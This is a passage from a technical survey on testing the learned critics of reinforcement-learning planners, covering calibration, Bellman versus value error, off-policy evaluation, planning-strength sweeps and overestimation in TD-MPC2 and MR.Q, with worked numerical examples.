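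Calibration error can fall without much effect on the Bellman error when most of the variation is within groups. If a group's average is off by 1 and its targets have a variance of 100, removing the error lowers the mean squared Bellman error only from 101 to 100. The Hopper result is therefore good evidence that the correction reduces calibration error, as it was designed to, but weak evidence that it makes predictions of long-run cost more accurate.

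The results also depended on the type of correction. A correction using equal groups chosen in advance reduced the calibration error less, to 0.874 and 0.860, and raised the Bellman error to 1.064 times its original value. A straight-line correction and one that refitted the increasing function on every pass could increase the calibration error. All of the corrections helped when the researchers trained the critic for 100 updates instead of 1,000.

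Simulated problems with known true values gave clearer evidence that the correction improved predictions. In one, the researchers stopped training after four rounds, which left the critic's predictions in a useful order but on the wrong scale. The correction reduced the mean squared value error by about 22%. In another, the rewards changed after training, and a correction fitted to a small recent batch reduced the error by 37%. Correction seems most useful for a critic that already ranks states well.

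### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

The Bellman error of a prediction is the prediction minus its average Bellman target. The value error is the prediction minus the true value, which is what we actually want to know. In Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, the two errors are related by

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

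where $\epsilon$ is the Bellman error and $\Delta$ is the value error. If the critic makes the same mistake about the next state, most of the error cancels.

Suppose every step costs 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the true cost is always 100. One critic predicts 90 in every state, and another predicts 101 and 99 in alternating states.

| Prediction | Bellman target | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
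| 90 everywhere | 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1 | −0.1 | −10 |
| 101, followed by 99 | 1 + 0.99 × 99 = 99.01 | +1.99 | +1 |
| 99, followed by 101 | 1 + 0.99 × 101 = 100.99 | −1.99 | −1 |

The critic that predicts 90 has ten times the value error of the other critic but only about one-twentieth of its Bellman error. These two critics have the highest and lowest possible ratios of value error to Bellman error. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, over the states the policy visits, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 at this discount factor can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

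Missing data make the problem worse. If the robot's data include the step from the corridor to the ramp but not the ramp itself, a critic can predict 0 for the ramp and 2 for the corridor. The corridor's Bellman error is then zero, even though its true cost is 11. A critic that predicted 100 for the ramp and 92 for the corridor would also have zero Bellman error.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training critics for expert policies on five simulated robots. One method, Bellman residual minimization (BRM), directly minimizes the squared Bellman error. FQE instead holds the targets fixed while fitting the critic to them. In the noisiest datasets, the behavior policy chose a completely random action half the time and added noise to its other actions. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error, and the mean absolute value error divided by the average true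 value.

| Simulated robot | BRM Bellman error | BRM value error | FQE Bellman error | FQE value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

On Humanoid, FQE's Bellman error was almost 7,000 times as large as BRM's, but its value error was less than a sixth as large. BRM also tended to have a lower Bellman error and a higher value error when both methods learned from a million steps of the expert policy itself, so missing data did not fully explain the mismatch.

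The Bellman error is still useful. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with the value error among critics trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own data. Its sign also helps, because the value error at a given start equals the average signed Bellman error divided by $1-\gamma$, where the average is over the states the policy visits from that start, weighted by discounting. For the critic that predicts 90, this gives −0.1/0.01 = −10, which is correct. But the tester needs to measure the average very precisely, because a mistake of 0.05 in it becomes a mistake of 5 in the value error.

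Random outcomes can give even a perfect critic a nonzero error on held-out data. If the next state's true cost is 90 or 110 with equal probability and $\gamma = 0.9$, a perfect critic misses each observed target by 9, so its mean squared error is 81 even though its true Bellman error is zero. Zitovsky and colleagues train a separate network to predict the average target for each state and action, then compare the critic with that network on the held-out trajectories. This removes the noise if the network is accurate.

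*Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that estimating the average target requires choosing the right kind of model, which is another model-selection problem. Zitovsky and colleagues answer that this choice is easier because the targets are observable, so ordinary held-out prediction error can guide it. Their answer is convincing about the noise, but the network doesn't undo the cancellation between neighboring errors. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic whose predictions are all 10 too low still has a Bellman error of only −0.1, which is easy to overlook.

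They also argue that earlier studies dismissed the Bellman error too quickly, because it can be used to pick good policies when the data are varied, the estimate is accurate and at least some critics have small errors. They bound the value error when every state and action appears in the data with probability at least $\psi$. With $\psi = 0.0001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the value error can be up to 10,000 times the Bellman error.

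### Off-policy evaluation as a substitute for rollouts

If running the policy is too dangerous or expensive, a tester can estimate its cost from data collected with another policy, which is called off-policy evaluation. The tester then compares the critic's prediction with this estimate instead of the realized cost.

Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the behavior policy. A trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities at each step. Suppose the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy prefers one of them 60% to 40%. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 50 steps, a thousand trajectories have an effective sample size of roughly 140 by the usual calculation. After 200 steps, it is less than one. Zitovsky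 and colleagues note that importance sampling usually has far too much variance to be useful.

FQE avoids these products by training a new critic for the policy. Both this critic and the one under test are learned, so either could be wrong. In the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues, FQE's value error on HalfCheetah rose from 0.03 with the expert's own data to 0.25 with the noisiest data. With errors of that size, comparing the two critics may not reveal a bias of 10%. FQE also has settings, such as the network size and the number of updates, that are hard to choose without rollouts.

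A tester can instead learn a model of the environment and simulate the policy in it. This works best when the state consists of a few numbers, because a model of camera images is much harder to learn accurately. If the planner already uses a learned world model, testing its critic in that same model would miss any error the critic and the model share.

Combined estimates, like the doubly robust target above, reduce the variance of importance sampling but also need a learned value function. With any of these methods, a large disagreement with the critic is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is weaker evidence that the critic is right. Even a few real rollouts would make the result much easier to trust.

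### Retraining the critic on independent data

A critic may be too optimistic because its training method always overestimates or because the policy exploits that particular critic's errors. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney et al., 2021) separated these explanations by training a second critic that had no influence on the policy.

They studied an algorithm that alternates between improving a policy and updating its critic, always with the same fixed dataset. Suppose that, because of this dataset, the critic makes the same one-step error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ whatever policy it evaluates. In reward units, its prediction is then

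$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The critic's errors act like an extra reward, and the policy learns to collect it. If the critic adds a nonexistent reward of 0.5 at one state, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ it overestimates the value of a policy that returns there every ten steps by about 5.2, and the value of a policy that stays there by 50. Each update moves the policy toward the error, and no new data arrive to correct it.

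Brandfonbrener and colleagues saved policies at various points during training on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They used a policy that imitated the behavior policy to collect 1,000 new trajectories, an independent dataset as large as the original, and trained new critics for the saved policies from scratch on this data. To estimate the true values, they ran three rollouts from each of 1,000 state-action pairs in the original data.

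The original critic overestimated the returns, but the independently trained critics didn't show the same bias. Both kinds of critic evaluated the same policies, so the training method alone can't explain the overestimation. The policy had been exploiting the original critic's errors, which the other critics didn't share. Double Q-learning applies the same principle by choosing an action with one critic and scoring it with another.

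The independent critics' squared error still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the behavior policy, because the data contained less information about what the policy would do. Independent data therefore removed the systematic optimism but not the difficulty of evaluating unfamiliar actions. The researchers show the comparison as histograms for a single task, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it usually is.

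A tester without a simulator can run a version of this control by setting aside half the trajectories before training. The tester trains the critic and policy on the first half as usual, then trains a new critic for the final policy on the second half. If the original critic predicts a cost of 8 for the policy's chosen actions and the new one predicts 10, the policy has probably exploited errors of about 2 in the original critic's predictions. Splitting the data leaves less for each critic, and both critics may make the same error if the same states are missing from both halves.

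### Critics that predict a range of outcomes

When a critic predicts a distribution of future costs instead of an average, the tester also has to check the distribution's spread.

The simplest check counts how often the realized cost falls at or below each predicted quantile. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) calls forecasts quantile calibrated if outcomes fall at or below the predicted median half the time, at or below the predicted 90% quantile 90% of the time, and so on. If only 75% of realized costs fall at or below the predicted 90% quantile, the critic underestimates how often high costs occur.

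*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the intervals of critics trained to predict quantiles. In two small simulated problems, intervals meant to contain 90% of returns contained fewer. The researchers corrected them with conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data. For example, if 90 of 100 held-out errors are at most 7, the new interval runs from 7 below the critic's average prediction to 7 above it. The corrected intervals contained close to 90% of returns, including when the data came from a different policy.

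Full returns weren't available, so Gan and colleagues added up the observed rewards over one to five steps and filled in the rest with a random draw from the critic's own predicted distribution. They used a discount factor of 0.8, which gives the critic's contribution a weight of 0.33 after five steps. At 0.99, the weight would still be 0.95, and reducing it to 0.33 would take 111 observed steps. The method may therefore work less well for agents that look far ahead. The intervals are also right only on average across states, so they could contain 99% of outcomes in easy states and 81% in equally common hard ones.

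A planner that tries to avoid risk needs a critic that can identify the riskier of two actions, not just one whose intervals have the right average width. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested three kinds of critic on this in simplified Atari games. He looked for states where the critic predicted that neither of its two highest-rated actions was better at every quantile. For example, this is true of an action that always costs 10 and one that costs either 5 or 15. For each action, he ran 2,000 rollouts from saved copies of the state.

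Rollouts contradicted between 40% and 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs, depending on the game and the kind of critic. For QR-DQN, the kind tested most, none of the trade-offs in 735 states was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the predicted trade-offs were randomly reassigned among the states, rollouts contradicted 81% of the strongest ones, compared with 79% for the real assignment, which suggests that the critics were no better than chance at locating risk.

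The test could detect risk when it existed. In an artificial game where Prasad controlled how risky each action was, the test confirmed 97% of the trade-offs, and the critic's predictions closely matched them. Real trade-offs may be rare or small in the Atari-style games, in which case the critics were predicting risks that didn't exist. Recalibrating the predictions didn't help, because their spread contained no usable information about the true risk.

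Prasad also describes two mistakes that gave him convincing but wrong results. When he first copied the game's state, he copied its random number generator too, so every rollout from that state had the same outcome and all the predicted risks looked false. This mistake would also ruin repeated rollouts for an ordinary critic, since 2,000 identical runs contain no more information than one. In his second attempt, he used only 200 rollouts and a fixed threshold for calling two distributions different. Two-thirds of the trade-offs passed, all because of noise. He now compares rollouts of a single action with each other to measure how much they differ by chance.

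## Measuring the gap as planning gets stronger

A critic can pass a calibration test because the held-out data contain few of the plans whose cost it underestimates. A planner selects for such plans, and a stronger search finds more of them. A tester can keep the critic fixed, strengthen the search, and check whether the realized cost falls along with the predicted cost.

### Running the sweep

The settings that control planning strength are the number of candidates, the length of the lookahead and the number of refinement rounds. Many planners refine their candidates with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps the best few, and samples the next round around them. To test one setting, the tester:

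1. Freezes the critic, the world model and the learned policy.
2. Chooses a set of starting states and uses the same ones throughout.
3. Raises the setting in steps and holds the other two fixed.
4. Lets the planner choose a plan from every start, and records the plan's predicted cost.
5. Executes the plan, continues with the policy whose cost the critic predicts, and records the realized cost.
6. Plots the average predicted cost and the average realized cost against the setting.

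The larger candidate sets should include the smaller ones. The lowest predicted cost can then only fall or stay the same as the sets grow, so a rise points to a bug. Some planners choose at random among their best candidates, so the tester should record the predicted cost of the plan the agent executes, which may not be the lowest.

The warning sign is that the predicted cost keeps falling while the realized cost stalls or rises. Suppose plans cost 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One critic's predictions have independent errors, also with a standard deviation of 1. Another critic predicts the exact cost of 199 plans in 200, but predicts 4 for the remaining one, which costs 20.

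| Candidates | Noisy critic, predicted | Noisy critic, realized | Rare large errors, predicted | Rare large errors, realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.97 | 10.05 |
| 10 | 7.82 | 8.91 | 8.24 | 9.03 |
| 100 | 6.45 | 8.23 | 6.12 | 12.42 |
| 1,000 | 5.42 | 7.71 | 4.02 | 19.91 |

With the noisy critic, the gap grows from 0 to −2.3, but the realized cost keeps falling. This growing gap is the selection effect described earlier and is no reason to search less. With the other critic, comparing 100 candidates is worse than choosing a plan at random. This critic's average error over random plans is only −0.08, which an ordinary test of bias would probably miss. A sweep that stopped at ten candidates would miss the problem too, so it makes sense to continue well past the setting the agent will use.

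Using the same starts at every setting also shows which episodes fail at one setting but not another. *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, a 2026 paper on finding the smallest sufficient planning budget, calls an episode broken if it succeeds with the full budget but fails with a smaller one, and rescued if the reverse happens. Suppose the full budget succeeds from 70 of 100 starts and a smaller one from 62, with 14 broken episodes and 6 rescued. Stronger planning helps overall, but the six rescued episodes are good places to look for optimistic errors. Pairing episodes by start also reduces the standard error of the 8-point difference from about 6.7 points to 4.4.

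### Published sweeps with frozen models

*CriticJEPA*, published in 2026, reports a very similar test. The researchers froze a three-level world model for Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze from images. They gave the planner 0, 10, 30 or 90 refinement steps at 720 saved states, then executed the plans from the same states. The extra steps improved the predicted score much more than the executed outcome.

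This planner refines its actions by gradient descent, so it is sensitive to how the critic's error changes with the action. Suppose the error is $0.01\sin(100a)$ for an action $a$. The error is never larger than 0.01, but its slope can reach 1. If the true cost falls by 0.5 for each unit of $a$, the predicted cost can still rise as $a$ increases, and the planner then decreases $a$ when it should increase it. A critic can therefore rank finished plans well but still have gradients that make them worse.

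This experiment is good evidence that a planner can exploit a learned score, but it does not measure a critic's bias, because the predicted cost was a distance to a goal rather than a forecast of accumulated cost. The comparison also covered only the steps before the next replanning, while the planner minimized the cost over its full lookahead, so the comparison could have missed a benefit that came later.

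*Goodhart in the Planner*, also from 2026, studies a scorer trained on human preferences between behaviors. The planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which weights each sampled plan by its score. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favor the highest-scoring plans. The researchers planned in the true simulator, so any failure came from the scorer, not from a world model.

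They also found a common measure of planning strength for the temperature and the number of samples. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the planner's weights and its original proposals:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \ln(N w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of plan $i$ among $N$ equally likely samples. Four plans with equal weights give a KL of 0. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45, and putting all the weight on one plan gives 1.39. Within each task, the true returns lay close to a single curve when plotted against the square root of the KL. If that holds for critics too, a tester could sweep the KL instead of two settings.

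*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives the most direct comparison for a planner that uses a learned value at the end of its lookahead. For each executed plan, the researchers subtracted the discounted return the agent received from the return the planner predicted. With a lookahead of ten steps, every planner overestimated the return by about the same amount, from 2.05 to 2.19. The researchers found no evidence that their combination of gradient-based optimization and sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

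They expected some optimism because they had trained the value function to predict better-than-average outcomes. The result suggests that this optimism, shared across the planners, was much larger than any extra error from the stronger optimizer. However, they compared a few planners rather than increasing one planner's budget to the point of failure.

Other sweeps report only how often the agent succeeds. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) varies the number of CEM rounds with the same frozen models, starts and random seeds. It scores plans by their distance either to the final goal or to a nearer target chosen by a learned method. The table gives success rates in percent for two tasks, moving a cube and pushing a T-shaped block.

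| CEM rounds | Cube, final goal | Cube, nearer target | PushT, final goal | PushT, nearer target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 11.7 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 40.6 | 1.6 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 44.5 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 59.4 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| 30 | 7.0 | 62.5 | 2.3 | 52.3 |

Thirty times as much search hardly helped when the planner targeted the final goal. The same world model and search did much better with a nearer target, so the problem was mostly the planner's objective.

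When the success rate stops rising, it is hard to tell why without the predicted cost. In *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026), one MPPI planner's success on PushT rose from 31% with two candidates to 59% with 16, then stayed near 60% up to 256. If the predicted cost also leveled off, the planner had probably found nearly the best plan it could. If the predicted cost kept falling, the later plans improved only according to the model's predictions.

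The space a planner searches can matter more than the amount of search. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) trained a policy that converts random noise into action sequences resembling those in its dataset. A planner can search over actions directly or over the noise that the policy converts into actions. Across 30 datasets, the policy succeeded 28.0% of the time without search. CEM over actions reduced this to 10.0%, while CEM over noise raised it to 40.2%. A different method of searching over noise reached 52.1%, and its success generally rose with more search rounds in three example tasks.

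Hu and Xu attribute the failure of action search to unfamiliar actions whose predicted scores are too high. This seems plausible, since the policy's noise is much less likely to produce such actions, but they didn't compare the predicted scores with realized returns. A sweep can therefore look safe with one way of generating candidates and fail with another, even with the same critic.

### Dividing the gap among its sources

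A planner's prediction can be wrong because of the world model's transitions, its step costs or the critic at the end. To separate these, the tester keeps the chosen plan fixed and replaces one learned part at a time with the simulator:

| Score for the same starting plan | Cost | Change attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| All parts learned | 20 | |
| Simulator supplies the states | 24 | Transition error: −4 |
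| Simulator also supplies the step costs | 25 | Step-cost error: −1 |
| A rollout of the learned policy replaces the critic | 31 | Final critic error: −6 |
| The planner replans throughout instead | 28 | Difference between policies: +3 |

Each error is the score before the replacement minus the score after it, so the first three add up to −11. The final critic error already includes the discount $\gamma^H$. The last row matters when the tester compares the prediction with the costs of an agent that keeps replanning. The total gap is then 20 − 28 = −8, because replanning avoids 3 of the 11 units of cost that the original prediction missed.

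A tester without a simulator can do most of this on the real robot. The tester executes the plan once to record the true states and step costs, then lets the learned policy take over to record the costs that follow. Testing many rejected plans from exactly the same state still requires a simulator.

The order of replacement can change the result. Suppose the world model predicts that the delivery robot will stay in the corridor, but it actually reaches the wet ramp. The learned step cost is 2 in both places, which is correct for the corridor, but the ramp costs 10. If the tester replaces the transitions first, the predicted cost stays at 2 and rises to 10 only when the step cost is replaced, so the whole error of 8 appears to come from the step cost. In the reverse order, it appears to come from the transitions. The error requires both faults, so the tester should try both orders and report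 any large difference.

Small transition errors can have large effects, because the agent's later actions depend on where it thinks it is. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound on the difference between true and predicted returns for a fixed policy with deterministic transitions:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{g L_r}{1 - g L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right), \qquad g = \gamma + \gamma L_\pi$$

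The terms $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest one-step errors in reward and transition. The constants $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ limit how sharply the reward, the policy and the next state can change with their inputs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_r = L_\pi = 1$ and $L_f = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the reward error by 10 and the transition error by 180. If $L_f$ rises to 0.6, the assumptions fail and the formula gives no bound. A low one-step transition error is therefore weak evidence that most of the gap comes from the critic.

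A tester can also let the planner search again after each replacement to measure how much better it would perform with that part corrected. In one such experiment, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaced the learned transitions with the simulator but kept the encoder, the cost and the planner. Each decision required simulating 300 candidate plans in each of 30 CEM rounds, or 9,000 in total.

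Perfect transitions raised success by 7 to 24 points on Cube and PushT with the paper's own cost, but lowered it by 5 to 8 points on TwoRoom, a navigation task, with a simple distance cost. Errors in the transitions and in the cost can cancel, so correcting only one can make the agent worse. These results come from one set of 100 start and goal pairs with a single planner seed, so a change of 5 points could also be chance.

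### Measurements with TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 is a widely used method that learns a world model, a critic and a policy together. In the standard configuration, its planner looks three steps ahead and compares 512 candidates in each of six rounds. The planner collects the data, but the critic's targets use the action that the learned policy would take in the next state:

$$r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The critic therefore has to estimate the value of actions that the planner may rarely take. If it overestimates one of these values, the data may never correct the mistake.

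In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured critic overestimation on four tasks. They compared the critic's predictions at the start of each task with the average discounted return of 100 episodes run with the learned policy, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Task | Action dimensions | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
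| Humanoid slide, with hands | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid run, with hands | 61 | 2,159% |

If the percentages are relative to the true return, the critic's prediction on the last task was almost 23 times too high. This may be partly because the true return was very low, which inflates any percentage error. The tasks also differ in much more than their number of action dimensions, so the trend is suggestive but doesn't show that the number of dimensions alone causes the error.

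Lin and colleagues chose task starts because bootstrapping passes errors back toward earlier states. They then trained the policy to stay closer to the planner's actions, which greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks. This supports their explanation that the mismatch between planner and policy was an important cause.

### Adding planning to MR.Q

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when MR.Q, a method that works well without planning, is given a planner. MR.Q learns to predict transitions and rewards, but only to obtain useful representations of states and actions, and it normally acts from its learned policy. The researchers added TD-MPC2's planning procedure, trained new agents, and compared the critics' predictions with the returns of whichever policy was acting.

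For each agent, they took 50 state-action pairs at intervals of 20 steps and ran 100 rollouts from each pair until the episode ended. Adding planning increased overestimation in nearly every environment. The agents also performed worse on most benchmarks, as these average final scores show:

| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
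| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On Gym, a score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches TD3. Some very large losses are not visible in the average. Planning reduced the return from 6,039 to 169 on Walker2d but raised it slightly on Ant, from 6,901 to 7,068.

MRS.Q is the researchers' corrected version of MR.Q with planning. It trains ten critics and uses the lowest of their reward predictions, both in the training targets and at the end of the planner's lookahead. It also removes the random exploration noise, changes how the network represents states, and gives more weight to predicting when episodes end. Overestimation fell considerably, and the Gym score rose to 1.54. But MRS.Q didn't beat plain MR.Q on DeepMind Control. On HumanoidBench, it chose actions twice as often as the other two methods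 in the table, which may have affected the comparison.

When Chang and colleagues returned to two critics but kept the other changes, the Gym score fell by 0.63, to about 0.91. This is good evidence that the larger ensemble mattered. The score was still above 0.67, so the other changes probably also helped. Using ten critics but averaging their predictions inside the planner lowered the score by 0.33. That change also affected training, because the planner collects the training data.

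The accuracy of the planner's predictions did not indicate whether planning would help. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to stand, the error in the predicted value of a plan was 4.0 for MR.Q and 41.2 for TD-MPC2, yet planning reduced MR.Q's score by 757 points and increased TD-MPC2's by 234.

Chang and colleagues observed that, of the environments they examined, planning improved MR.Q only on Ant, where overestimation was also lowest. They take this correlation as support for their account, but poor performance can also increase overestimation. If planning makes the agent fall early, for whatever reason, the realized return drops and the same prediction becomes a larger overestimate. The experiment with different numbers of critics is better evidence that overestimation itself does harm.

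### Which policy's returns to use

Lin and colleagues compared the critic with the learned policy, while Chang and colleagues compared it with the planner whenever the planner was acting. In reward units, the two measurements are related by

$$\hat V - V^{\text{planner}} = (\hat V - V^\pi) + (V^\pi - V^{\text{planner}})$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's prediction and $\pi$ is the learned policy. Suppose the critic predicts 58, the learned policy earns 50 and the planner earns 60. The critic overestimates the policy it was trained to evaluate by 8, but underestimates the agent's actual return by 2. Someone debugging the critic's training needs the first figure, whereas someone forecasting the agent's performance needs the second.

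If the planner does better than the learned policy, a critic that overestimates the planner's returns overestimates the policy's by even more. But if the planner does worse, with a return of only 30, a critic that correctly predicts 50 for the learned policy appears to overestimate by 20. The gap of 20 could then come entirely from the world model or the search. Testers should run rollouts with both the planner and the learned policy when they can.

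Neither study raises planning strength while keeping one trained critic fixed. Lin and colleagues compare tasks, and Chang and colleagues compare separately trained agents. Their results show that agents trained with a planner can have very optimistic critics. They don't show how quickly the gap would grow if an already trained agent considered more candidates.

### Why longer lookahead can shrink the gap

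Unlike adding candidates, increasing the lookahead also reduces the critic's weight. If the critic underestimates cost by 10 in every state, it contributes $-10\gamma^H$ to the error after $H$ steps of lookahead. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this is −5.9 after five steps and −1.2 after twenty, so the gap shrinks even though the critic is no better. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the figures are −9.5 and −8.2, so the effect is weak for short lookaheads. With TD-MPC2's three steps, the critic keeps 97% of its weight.

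A longer lookahead discounts the final critic error more heavily. To avoid mistaking the smaller contribution for a more accurate critic, the tester can divide it by $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a contribution of −1.2 after twenty steps corresponds to a critic error of about −10. The critic's error may also have really changed, because a longer lookahead reaches different final states.

Meanwhile, errors from the world model accumulate. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive a bound on the loss from planning with a model whose states are networks of connected items. With little discounting, an error of fixed size in each step's reward contributes in proportion to $H$. If past transition errors persist without growing, they contribute in proportion to

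$$0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (H-1) = \frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

because an error made at one step affects every later step. At three steps, both factors are 3. At ten steps, the reward factor is 10 and the transition factor is 45. If each transition error grows by half at every step, the transition factor becomes about 207. In their simulations, the loss from planning was substantially larger at 32 steps than at one step.

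In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, the planners' optimism rose from 2.05–2.19 at ten steps of lookahead to 2.20–2.44 at twenty and 2.41–2.56 at thirty. The critic's weight alone would predict a decrease. At a discount factor of 0.99, a constant critic error that produced a gap of 2.1 at ten steps would produce a gap of only about 1.7 at thirty. Accumulating model errors could explain the increase, but the researchers used a different set of world models for the longer lookaheads, and that change may be responsible instead.

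### When the search fails

A longer lookahead can also make an agent worse when every prediction is correct. Chang and colleagues give the example of a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and every other action traps it permanently. The only reward comes at the end of the chain. A planner that samples actions at random finds a useful plan only if at least one sample consists entirely of forward moves. With $A$ actions, a lookahead of $n$ steps and $m$ samples, the probability is

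$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, this is 0.63 at three steps, 0.095 at four and about $10^{-7}$ at ten. The critic and world model are perfect throughout. An agent that took the action with the highest predicted value at each step would reach the end every time.

With this failure, increasing the lookahead in a sweep worsens both the predicted value and the outcome of the best plan the search finds, and the two still match. When the search exploits the critic's optimistic errors, the predicted value improves but the outcome doesn't.

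Better proposals can solve the problem. Suppose a learned policy chooses the forward action 90% of the time. A ten-step sample from it then has a 0.35 probability of being all forward moves, so 24 samples almost certainly include at least one such sequence. Planners like the one in TD-MPC2 mix samples from the learned policy with random ones, so the chain overstates how badly they search. But if the policy never chooses the forward action, its samples don't help.

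*Search or Scoring?* (2026) identifies the cause of a planning failure by comparing the planner's candidates with a better reference plan. If the reference plan has a lower predicted cost than every candidate, the search failed, because the planner would have chosen that plan if it had found it. If some candidate has an equal or lower predicted cost, the scoring failed. For example, suppose the reference plan is a demonstration with a real cost of 8, and the candidate with the lowest predicted cost has a real cost of 12. If their predicted costs are 8 and 11, the search failed, and more candidates may help. If they are 8 and 7, the scoring failed, and more search may make things worse.

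The paper also calculates how much better the reference plan must be for a search label to be likely. If prediction errors are independent of the true costs and behave roughly like Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a sufficient advantage over all the candidates in $C$ is

$$\sigma\sqrt{8\ln\left(\frac{2(|C|+1)}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. For 300 candidates and a 5% error rate, this is about $8.7\sigma$. A smaller advantage may still be enough, because the formula is a worst-case bound. It also assumes that the planner chose its candidates without seeing their errors. CEM violates this assumption by sampling around plans that scored well, so the paper treats the result as a prediction to test, not a guarantee.

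### Retraining between settings

If a tester trains a new agent at each planning setting, the planner changes the training data as well as the plans. A stronger planner may find and try overestimated actions, which gives the critic the data it needs to correct its estimates. It may also avoid states that the learned policy would visit, leaving the errors there uncorrected. Comparing these agents therefore mixes the effects of different training data with the effect of stronger search.

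Suppose someone trains one critic with a weak planner and another with a strong planner, then tests both with both planners. The gaps, in cost units, are:

| | Tested with the weak planner | Tested with the strong planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the weak planner | −2 | −6 |
| Trained with the strong planner | −1 | −3 |

For the critic trained with the weak planner, switching to stronger search triples the gap from −2 to −6. Training with the strong planner then halves it to −3. Comparing each critic only with its own planner gives just the −2 and −3, which makes stronger planning seem to matter little. The off-diagonal cells, which pair each critic with the other planner, are needed to see both effects and require no additional training.

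Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 agents trained with lookaheads of one and three steps on the humanoid running task. Both critics were far too optimistic. With the one-step lookahead, the error grew almost in proportion to training time over two million steps. With the three-step lookahead, it grew faster at first but slowed later. These curves show how critics develop under different planners. If both critics were saved, running each with both lookaheads could separate the effect of search from that of training.

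## Errors in states the agent never reaches

Comparing predicted with realized costs, in a planning sweep or any other test, can reveal errors only in plans that the agent executes. If the agent never reaches a state, no realized cost can contradict the critic's prediction there, so the measured bias can be zero however wrong that prediction is. The error starts to matter when conditions change, for example when a corridor is blocked, the agent starts from a new point or a stronger planner is used.

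### Two critics with the same score

Suppose two critics agree on every prediction that a test uses and lead the agent to choose the same actions throughout. The agent then follows the same trajectories and incurs the same costs with either critic, apart from chance. The bias, the calibration table and the Bellman error depend only on these predictions and costs, so they are the same for both critics, however much the critics differ elsewhere. Running more episodes makes these measures more precise but doesn't help distinguish the critics.

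For example, suppose the delivery robot chooses among three routes:

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 4 | 50 |
| Predicted by Critic 1 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Predicted by Critic 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

With either critic, the robot always takes A and incurs the predicted cost of 10, so the measured bias is zero and calibration is perfect. But Critic 1 overestimates the cost of B by 16 and underestimates the cost of C by 38. The test doesn't detect these errors, or that taking B would save 6 on every trip. If builders close A, the robot with Critic 1 takes C and incurs a cost of 50, while the robot with Critic 2 takes B and incurs a cost of 4.

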